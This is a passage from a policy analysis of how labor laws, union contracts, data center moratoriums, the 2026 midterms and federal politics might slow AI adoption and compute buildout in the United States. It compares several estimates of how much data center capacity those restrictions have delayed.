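California already required employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff (at least 50 people within 30 days at a site that has employed 75 or more). *SB 951* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps the notice period at 60 days. If AI or other automation causes the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must now state this at the top of the notice, along with the number of jobs being cut, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system.

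An earlier draft would have had more effect. It required 90 days' notice, applied to displacements of as few as 25 workers, and gave those workers first bid on other jobs with the employer. It also required notice when an employer stopped hiring for a job because of AI. The final law only directs a state agency to study such hiring freezes and report by January 1, 2028. A company doesn't have to file anything if it replaces departing workers with AI or lays off 49 people in a month.

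The law might still produce useful numbers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) says policymakers lack reliable data on AI's part in layoffs and hiring freezes, and California will now publish quarterly totals. But New York added a box to its layoff forms in March 2025 for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and by early 2026 none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it. Either AI was causing few layoffs or employers didn't want to admit it, and the forms can't show which. California asks for more detail, but employers still decide what counts as a "substantial" cause.

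A duty to consult workers before introducing AI would do more to slow it. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. Some unions have won such a duty themselves. In March 2026 Cal State's faculty union withdrew a complaint against the Sacramento campus after the campus agreed to meet the union before introducing bots mainly meant to do union members' work or evaluate faculty. The agreement doesn't give the union a veto.

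### Hollywood's price for AI

Hollywood's unions won limits on AI by striking. Writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023. Under their contract, AI can't be the author of a script, and a studio can't make a writer use it. A studio must tell writers when material it gives them is AI-generated, and can't use that material to reduce their credit or pay. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

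Actors, who struck for 118 days that year, had a different concern: that a studio could scan a performer once and use the digital copy forever. Their contract requires studios to get a performer's consent for a digital replica, give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it, and pay the performer. Studios may also create synthetic performers who aren't based on any one actor, but they must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Video game performers won their own consent and pay terms in 2025, after a strike of almost a year.

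These terms make AI less attractive as a cheap substitute for a known actor, but they do much less to keep it out of filmmaking. In July 2025 Netflix said it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the series *El Eternauta*, and that this was about ten times faster than using ordinary visual effects. The writers' and actors' contracts don't cover visual effects artists, many of whom have no union.

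The unions also soon had to bargain for these protections again, because the writers' contract expired on May 1, 2026, and the actors' on June 30. The models on the market can change completely over a term that short, which gives the unions a chance to tighten the rules and the studios a chance to loosen them.

A tax credit can also raise the cost of replacing people with AI. Merchant describes a new California law that gives local newsrooms $20,000 a year for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. A newsroom with eight reporters would receive $145,000. If it replaced one with AI, it would lose $15,000, so the switch would save money only if the AI cost less than the reporter's salary minus $15,000.

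### Taxis and trucks without drivers

Self-driving vehicles are a better test than office work, because anyone can see whether a car has a driver. San Francisco's officials fought robotaxis hard in 2023. They complained that the cars blocked fire engines and buses, while protesters stopped some cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. But state agencies license such vehicles in California, and that August they let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

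The city had been unable to stop Cruise's robotaxis, but the state suspended the company's permits after an accident in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept growing, from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, across several cities.

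Opponents have done better where the law was already on their side. New York State requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting robotaxis operate commercially outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later for lack of support. By then Phoenix had had driverless taxis for more than five years. The law doesn't explain all of New York's delay, since Waymo started in places with easy weather. In Boston, the Teamsters union supported a 2025 proposal by city councilors to require a human safety operator in every self-driving vehicle.

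In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving vehicles. Governor Newsom vetoed it (LAist, *Gov. Newsom vetoed three bills*), and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. Heavy driverless trucks still stayed off the state's roads, because the motor vehicle department's own rules excluded them. In 2025 the department proposed lifting that exclusion.

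Texas has been more welcoming to self-driving vehicles and doesn't let its cities regulate them. The company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, at the request of the truck's manufacturer, it put a person back in the driver's seat, which unions had spent years trying to require by law in California.

### Use of AI kept growing

No study has measured whether these limits slow the use of AI. None could have done so yet for California's 2026 laws, because SB 947 doesn't take effect until July 2027 and most of the others take effect in January. The best available check is to compare the number of people each limit covers with the growth of AI use in their field. Most of the usage figures are national and already old.

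Gallup found that the share of American employees using AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The American Medical Association reported that use among doctors rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. Paperwork was among doctors' most common uses, and AB 1979 exempts most of it. In American Bar Association surveys, use among lawyers rose from 11 to 30 percent over the same period.

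| Limit | Who it covers | What remains allowed | Use in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2148, public schools | About 300,000 teachers, plus other staff | AI tools, larger classes | 60% of US teachers in 2024–25 (Gallup) |
| SB 928, Cal State | About 29,000 faculty | AI tools, larger classes | ChatGPT for all students and faculty |
| AB 1979, clinical work | Licensed staff in California health facilities | Advice, routine paperwork | 38% to 66% of US doctors, 2023–24 |
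| Law on legal work | About 200,000 active California lawyers | Drafts that a lawyer reviews | 11% to 30% of US lawyers, 2023–24 |
| SB 947, firing and discipline | Most of California's roughly 18 million employees | Automated advice that a human checks | No count of automated firings |
| Hollywood contracts | About 11,500 writers and 160,000 performers | AI with consent and pay; AI in visual effects | No comparable figures |
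| Human-driver rule, New York | Taxi and ride-hailing drivers | Testing with a person at the wheel | No commercial driverless taxis as of February 2026 |

Every limit in the table except the human-driver rule still allows most of the growing uses of AI. SB 947 covers by far the most people but restricts employers very little, while SB 928 is strict about who may teach but covers a tiny share of the state's workforce. AI use might have grown even faster without licensing and union contracts, but any such effect is too small to see in figures like these.

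The figures also count anyone who uses AI, however lightly, so a doctor who dictates notes to AI once a month counts the same as a hospital that has reorganized its wards around AI. A rule that requires a human decision could have little effect on the doctor but a large effect on the hospital, because it stops the hospital from taking doctors out of the process altogether. As AI improves, more of its value will come from working without supervision, and AB 1979 will keep hospitals from more of that value than it does today.

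### Could mild rules help AI spread?

Some of these laws may make AI easier to adopt. A hospital that was unsure how it could legally use AI now has a list of permitted uses and can tell nervous patients that a professional makes the final decision. SB 947 exempts companies that follow its notice rules from most similar requirements in other state laws. Cal State can cite SB 928 to professors who worry that its ChatGPT contract is a first step toward replacing them. The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960 likewise made new methods acceptable to the union.

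The evidence for this argument is suggestive at best. AI use was already growing quickly before the laws passed, and the neutrality of the hospitals and the university doesn't show that the rules encouraged them to buy more of it. The effect should be strongest where fear of lawsuits or staff revolts is the main obstacle to using AI, and weak where the software isn't good enough yet.

Unions can answer that a mild law is a first step, and that they will demand more as AI takes more jobs. "We must continue to push for regulations," said Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, on the day Newsom signed the package. They have some reason for encouragement, since Newsom vetoed SB 7 in 2025 but signed its successor in 2026. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that he also did not rule out calling a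 special session on AI, though his term ends in January.

But California's SB 947, SB 951 and AB 2148 all lost their most demanding provisions in the legislature, in a year when unions had unusual influence over a governor with national ambitions. Large job losses could reverse that pattern, especially if SB 951's notices clearly show that AI caused them, but the losses could also come too late to affect a takeoff. The state's report on AI and hiring is due in January 2028, while Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

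## How far opposition to data centers has slowed construction

Opponents of AI can block a data center more easily than they can stop people from using chatbots. A data center needs land, water, electricity and permits, and many of the officials who grant the permits answer to voters who live nearby. *Resolved*, a brief for debaters, cites the Congressional Research Service to show that siting, zoning and permitting are mostly state and local matters. A county board can therefore block a project even if the president supports the company behind it.

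Residents near data centers complain about power bills, noise, water use and pollution from gas generators, often for facilities that employ few people once they are running (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). By Olson's logic, these residents can organize more easily than office workers scattered across the country, because they live in one place, share a local government, and bear most of the nuisance themselves. Developers also find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules, than a few statehouses (Aton 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

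State officials also have leverage over projects because data centers need electricity. A data center can draw power from the public grid, which requires the grid operator's approval, or generate its own, usually by burning gas, which requires an air pollution permit. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, expects on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. If so, air permits will matter more than they do today.

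### From county pauses to statewide freezes

The first moratoriums mostly covered places where nobody was building. By April 2026, at least four Indiana counties had passed them. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) found that none of these counties had a data center and that no project planned there had got beyond an early stage. In May, Hill County passed the first moratorium in Texas, according to SemiAnalysis posts collected by PulseAugur.

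Local bans then became more frequent. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* counts 42 in 58 days in June and July. Aton reports that by early August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote development standards. In October, Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* put the total above 300.

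Maine nearly became the first state to pause data center construction. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new facilities above 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill in April because lawmakers wouldn't exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers. The pause would have affected little construction, since Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 megawatts of planned capacity in the state.

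On July 14, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide data center moratorium. At the time, more than 12 gigawatts of large power users, including data centers, were seeking connections to the state's grid. According to DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market*, the order stops new and expanded projects of 50 megawatts or more for one year but lets existing data centers keep operating. State lawmakers had wanted to set the limit at 20 megawatts.

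Texas followed within three weeks, although its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called the state the "epicenter of AI development" the previous November. On August 3 Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit of the projects waiting to connect. On September 21, six weeks before he faced reelection, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data center projects. The second order kept developers from getting around the first by building their own gas plants, since they could no longer get air permits for them.

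Oregon had already frozen data center development on state land. On October 9 it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers. The results favored restrictions or opposed development everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship of Georgia after campaigning for a statewide pause, and in Texas the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising a stricter moratorium than his. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 76 percent of voters nationwide opposed a new data center in their own community.

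### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how much construction all this has stopped range from trivial to enormous, mostly because they measure different things.

Data Center Watch reported that about $130 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Zafar (2026) cites this figure alongside New York's order in *Hochul's Data Center Moratorium Lands as $130 Billion in Projects Stalled Nationwide*. Such a total combines projects that officials killed with projects that are waiting for a hearing. It also sounds larger in dollars than in electricity. SpaceX plans a $24 billion data center in south Texas with a gas plant of about 750 megawatts. At that ratio, $130 billion would correspond to roughly 4 gigawatts.

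SemiAnalysis reviewed projects individually and in September identified roughly 20 gigawatts in places with local restrictions. It estimated that only 1.5 gigawatts faced delay. Most of the rest either had legal protection or wouldn't need the affected permit until after the pause had expired. By mid-October the estimate was 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, in three projects. But the October figure leaves out the Texas permit freeze, which was by then the most important restriction in the country.

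Goldman Sachs warned that pauses could affect about 45 percent of planned expansion. This measures exposure, so it is comparable to SemiAnalysis's 20 gigawatts in restricted areas rather than the 1.5 gigawatts that analysts expected to be delayed. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026), published just after the election, also measures exposure, as the share of planned capacity in states that favor a pause. A project in one of those states may already have every permit it needs. Goldman's analysts have argued that local opposition isn't slowing development, partly because they expect local reviews to produce clearer rules that make later projects easier to approve.

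| Source | Figure | What it measures | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | $130 billion, early 2026 | Value of projects blocked or delayed | Buyers of its reports |
| SemiAnalysis, September | 1.5 of 20 GW | Capacity in restricted areas likely to be late | Cloud companies, chip suppliers, investors |
| SemiAnalysis, October | 2.3 of 21 GW | The same, without the Texas permit freeze | The same |
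| Goldman Sachs | 45 percent | Planned expansion that pauses could affect | The bank's clients |

Data Center Watch sells its reports to people who worry about political risk, which gives it a reason to find a lot of that risk. SemiAnalysis sells its *Datacenter Industry Model* to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. They need accurate dates, but many of them also have a lot of money at stake in the buildout and would like to hear that it is on schedule. SemiAnalysis still has the best method of the three for this purpose, because it checks whether each project needs the permit that officials are withholding. Outsiders mostly can't verify its findings without buying the data.

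Data centers also run late for reasons other than politics. According to Goldman Sachs, only about 72 percent of those due to open within four quarters have historically opened on time, and shortages of equipment and labor are the most common causes of delay. By that standard, losing 2.3 of 21 gigawatts to local moratoriums adds little to the usual delays.

There is also a dispute over how much capacity is under construction. In February Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had found 5 gigawatts under construction for 2026. Sightline expected about 12 gigawatts to open in the United States that year, so headlines soon announced that half of the country's new data centers would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that satellite images showed the two largest cloud companies building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves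 alone. SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 over the previous six months by about 1 percent for sites that cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5 percent for sites they rent.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that many of the "canceled" projects never had much chance. In April the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, mostly from data centers, in a state whose record demand is about 85 gigawatts. They consider 311 gigawatts of the data center demand in these requests "phantom". When a county turns down a project with no customer, no equipment on order and no power, the count of blocked projects rises without any reduction in the supply of chips.

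### How opponents delayed a campus in New Mexico

Opposition can also delay a project that has money and a customer. The clearest example is a campus that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The plan was to power it with two separate gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State reviewers calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. The state received about 7,155 public comments, and in March it moved its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing.

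Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which pollute far less. But fuel cells also run on gas, which had to come through a new pipeline. The New Mexico State Land Office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and environmental groups intervened in the federal case. In May, federal regulators opened a full review that required a study of other routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029, at least a year and a half after Oracle's date.

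Opponents were only partly responsible for that. The developers had chosen a design that barely fit the rules and a site with no pipeline, which gave objectors far more to challenge than an ordinary project would. Knuhtsen and colleagues conclude that local opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size, but can delay it by enough months that it misses important deadlines.

### Most of 2027 is under construction and most of 2028 is not

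A permit freeze has little effect on data centers that already have their permits. Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 gigawatts of new capacity in the 20 leading states in 2027. Roughly three-quarters of it was under construction by November 1, so very little that happened in the midterms could stop it.

One forecast for 2028 is 62.2 gigawatts of net additions to data center capacity across the United States, most of which hadn't broken ground. About 18 gigawatts of the total, close to 30 percent, is in Texas. Before the election, the same forecasters estimated how much capacity the candidates' positions would put at risk in 13 states with large 2028 plans. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, the capacity at risk would be the roughly 30 gigawatts planned for those states in 2028. If the less restrictive candidate won every race, it would be 5.7 gigawatts.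 In either case, how much of that capacity is delayed depends on which permits each project still needs and how long a pause lasts.

Nine of the 20 major-party nominees in those races, split about evenly between the two parties, wanted a pause. The other eleven wanted conditions, such as a study of water use, payment for grid upgrades or an end to secrecy agreements with local officials. Barkin and colleagues worry much less about conditions, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change a cooling system and keep building. Amazon and Google have already begun to give up the secrecy agreements. But one of the SemiAnalysis posts on PulseAugur points out that conditions written into law can outlast any moratorium, and that a one-year pause gives a government time to write the law it wants.

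The 2028 forecast of 62.2 gigawatts is ambitious, at about three times the 21 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2026. Goldman's analysts expect only about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, and a smaller share in later years. If turbines or electricians run short, many of the projects that politicians appear to delay in 2028 would have been late anyway, so subtracting those projects' capacity from the forecast would overstate how much opponents slowed construction.

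### The Texas freeze lasted eight weeks

Barkin and colleagues called a long permit freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast, but the freeze Abbott ordered was short and had many loopholes.

On October 19 two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, reported that the TCEQ had taken 35 actions on data center permits since Abbott ordered the pause. According to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026), the agency had fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them, approved stormwater coverage for 11, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three. Abbott's press secretary answered that the pause applied to approving permits, not to processing them, and that the agency had approved none. That is hard to reconcile with the stormwater approvals, or with the agency's later decision to suspend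 17 construction approvals, shut down the automated system that had granted them, and make developers apply on paper.

Hinojosa's campaign had called the pause a "scam" that Abbott would probably lift the day after the vote. On November 13, ten days after Abbott lost, his office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect nearby communities. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, and one of the first went to the gas plant for SpaceX's data center. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) points out that community impact was only one of several issues Abbott had asked officials to examine, and that his September letter had told the agency to wait until ERCOT "completes its review". ERCOT had answers from 433 of 465 projects but did not plan to publish its findings until December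 10.

The August halt on grid connections is a separate restriction and may last longer. ERCOT said it would not approve any large data centers to come online until after the midterms, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Regulators plan to discuss the audit on December 17.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19. She can replace Abbott's directives that day and choose who chairs the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality and the Public Utility Commission. She has promised to stop new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. The regular session ends on May 31, and laws passed in the spring generally take effect on September 1. A moratorium that began on her first day would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, or about seven and a half months if it ended when the new laws took effect.

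If it delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by that long, and those projects would otherwise have opened at an even rate through the year, between 6 and 11 gigawatts would slip into 2029. The actual amount would almost certainly be smaller, because some projects already have their permits and others have about nine weeks between the two freezes to get them.

It is also unclear how strict Hinojosa will be. She wants developers to use licensed union labor, give up secrecy agreements and show that households won't pay more for power or water. A well-funded company could meet most of those demands. "It is not that I hate data centers," she told CNN after winning. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think Abbott's rush to issue permits before he leaves has made a quick deal less likely, because Democrats will now press her to take a firm stand. Repealing the state's sales tax exemption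 for data centers has clearer support, with 23 state senators behind the bill, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee.

### Where blocked projects go

Refusing a data center in one place slows AI much less if the chips go somewhere else. Iceotope, which makes cooling equipment, writes of the $785 billion that the largest cloud companies are investing that "the capital doesn't disappear, it relocates." That is probably true of much of the money, but specific projects that moved are harder to find than projects that stopped.

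Some blocked projects have barely moved. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which would have given it city water. The developer kept the same land, outside the city limits, and switched to a design cooled mainly by air. In Wisconsin, Microsoft gave up a site in the village of Caledonia in October 2025 after residents objected. A few months later the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant approved plans for 15 more Microsoft data centers, near a campus the company was already building there. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much of the Caledonia project went into that expansion, but the expansion shows how easily a company could evade a moratorium on new sites by building more at existing ones. New York's order prevents this, perhaps intentionally, by also covering expansions.

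Goldman's analysts note that developers also prepare for refusals, often by applying in several regions at once and going ahead only at the best site. An early refusal may therefore waste a few months of paperwork. A late refusal wastes much more time, because a typical data center takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say that getting from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. A developer that loses its power supply halfway through will usually stay and look for another way to get power, as Oracle did in New Mexico.

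Moving also gets harder as developers have fewer other places to build, and Texas would be the hardest state to replace. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that only Virginia has more data centers in operation and that Texas has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction. Developers went there for plentiful energy, cheap land and friendly officials. Few other states could offer all three for another 18 gigawatts of data centers at short notice.

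Some construction could move to other countries. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and cautiously resumed in 2022. Developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia, which had very little capacity in 2021 and hundreds of megawatts in operation by 2025. But that shift took several years and involved far less power than Texas is planning. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) also reports moratoriums in force in numerous jurisdictions around the world, so a company that leaves the United States to avoid one may face another. The morning after the election, Elon Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now", but his company got its Texas air permit before the end of the month.

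## Whether national governments will hold AI back or protect it

Most of the moratoriums and workplace rules passed so far come from states, counties and cities. Congress could override many of them or extend them nationwide, but by early December 2026 it had done neither. Democrats will control both houses from January, and most voters want stricter rules for AI. But Donald Trump can veto any bill until January 2029.

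### What voters want

The share of Americans who favor restraint on AI depends on the poll question. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages AI's risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. The question included the usual reason for speed, which most polls leave out, but few people would say they oppose being careful. In October 2026, 64 percent of Americans described AI's development as "too fast," according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A September poll covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) asked more directly about a slowdown, and just over half said that slowing AI development would be good.

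In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), the share of respondents who saw too little regulation of AI rose only from 65 percent in early spring to 68 percent in early summer. With about 1,300 people in each survey, that increase could be due to chance. Heavy users of AI were modestly less likely to want more regulation than people who don't use it, at 63 percent compared with 71 percent.

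The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) reports on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters from early October. In the poll, 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition and 60 percent for illegal immigration. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter regulation, but only 56 percent of voters, and 43 percent of Republicans, supported limits on building data centers. Republican politicians can therefore back safety rules at little risk with their own voters, but a national construction freeze would divide those voters.

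Voters also disagree about who should write the rules. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes federal override of state AI laws, cites a poll in which voters trusted states over the federal government by more than three to one. In a Fox poll that offered more choices, 28 percent picked the technology industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

### Did AI decide the midterms?

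National governments probably won't slow AI enough to change its takeoff. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), which draws on the same survey, describes an electorate exhausted by Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centers a major factor, and that most opponents of a local data center backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

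The main evidence on the other side comes from Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". That count is weak evidence without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If Newsweek had rated 80 percent of all House Republicans as boosters, we would expect about 12 of the 15 losers to be boosters even if AI policy had no effect on the results.

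South Carolina is the most plausible case of AI changing a result. Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat there after running ads that called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". But Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas and Texas that night, so the national swing could explain her win too. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the election as a whole. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives anger over data centers more credit for the Democrats' wins.

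Politicians may act on the second interpretation even if the first is correct. Hashim notes that some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches.

### What the industry got for its money

Campaigns funded by the AI industry did badly in November, though the most widely quoted totals exaggerate how badly. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency spending together. The side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on a single Ohio race.

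The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, gets much of its funding from an OpenAI executive and from OpenAI's investors. It entered one competitive general-election race, in South Carolina, and lost. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First favors more regulation, so it had an interest in describing the results that way.

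The companies had spent far more in the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), found that the two networks spent $50.7 million at that stage. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and who lost his primary. Leading the Future also reported $34 million in cash shortly before the general election, so a legislator who takes on the industry still has reason to expect an expensive primary.

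### Which bills would reach a takeoff

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites the bill as a sign of a new politics of AI and work. The moratorium would slow the growth of compute, but mostly from 2028, because builders have already started most of the capacity due in 2027.

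The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers the most capable models. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Hashim expects a stronger replacement to pass within months. It would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and interfere less with state laws.

AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes other Democratic plans. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards and companies to be liable when their AI causes harm. Chuck Schumer, who expects to lead the Senate, prioritizes protecting households from higher power bills.

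| Proposal | What it limits | Likely effect on a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium | Construction | Less compute, mostly from 2028 |
| Protection from higher power bills | Construction, by raising its cost | Small |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Use and release | Indirect; companies may keep more models to themselves |
| Independent testing | Release | Small, unless it covers internal models |
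| Government approval of the most powerful models | Release, possibly internal use | Large only if companies need approval before internal use |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next one | Direct |

None of the plans in the Reuters report would limit training or make a company wait before using a new model for research. Testing could still have that effect if Congress applied the law to unreleased models. Otherwise a company could put off the test by keeping the model internal.

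### The president's veto

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. By Hashim's count the morning after the election, Democrats could end up with as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would then need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. They would need only four Republican senators to get a bill past a filibuster, but Trump would still have to sign it.

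Hashim thinks Trump might hold AI back, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied him to the AI industry. Trump has shown little sign of this so far. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. Several developers then agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, with no stated penalty for breaking them. Three days after the election, Trump promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" through AI.

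His administration has been more willing to act on security. In June, an executive order modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, and the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models. He would find a testing requirement like those measures easier to accept than a moratorium.

Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James told Reuters. Trump would then have to block the bill, for example the defense budget, to stop the rules. Mills thinks a crisis could overcome Trump's opposition and that legislation is much more likely than people expect.

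Democratic leaders haven't taken up their own members' proposal for a construction moratorium, and that is a more basic obstacle than the veto. Schumer is concerned about who pays for the electricity. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that also foster innovation. But Democrats can investigate without a new law, because from January their committees can make AI executives testify under oath, including about models the public has never used.

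### Attempts to override state laws

Congress could also protect AI by stopping the states from regulating it. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in a budget bill, enforced by withholding federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

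A Democratic Congress is unlikely to pass such a ban as a standalone bill. It might accept a narrower one as part of a deal that gives the industry a single national rulebook and safety advocates mandatory testing. In 2025, Google asked the government to override only state laws that affect frontier models. A deal on those terms would replace safety laws such as California's SB 53 but could leave zoning and workplace rules alone, so most of the resistance that has slowed AI's use or construction would remain.

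### How much growth depends on AI

Governments now also risk hurting their own economies if they restrict AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) called AI an engine of US growth and reported that, as of March, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. If they spent it within a year, that would equal about 2 percent of US output. The spending adds less than that to growth because much of it goes to imported chips.

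Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms. Reuters attributed the fall partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI, a warning to legislators that a strict law might reduce voters' retirement savings. But investors also doubted that AI spending would pay off. If that doubt grows, investment could fall without any law, and politicians would have less of a boom to protect. For now, analysts expect capital spending to stay strong in 2027 (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*).

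### The race with China

The most common argument in Washington against restraining AI is that China won't slow down. If the United States delays its own models, the argument goes, the world will get the same systems a little later from an authoritarian government, which will use them for surveillance and war. The argument is strongest when applied to a takeoff. A six-month lead ordinarily puts a country only six months ahead, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the lead could grow every month, and the other country might never catch up.

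AI companies have cited competition with China when asking the government for favors. In a submission to the US government quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from 781 proposed state AI laws. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American AI would hand power to adversaries. Three years later, he proposed slowing the growth of capabilities.

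Abiri argues that sacrificing regulation to win the AI race makes sense only if a lead would last, rules would slow development enough to matter, and getting there first would bring more security than rushing takes away, and he rejects all three premises.

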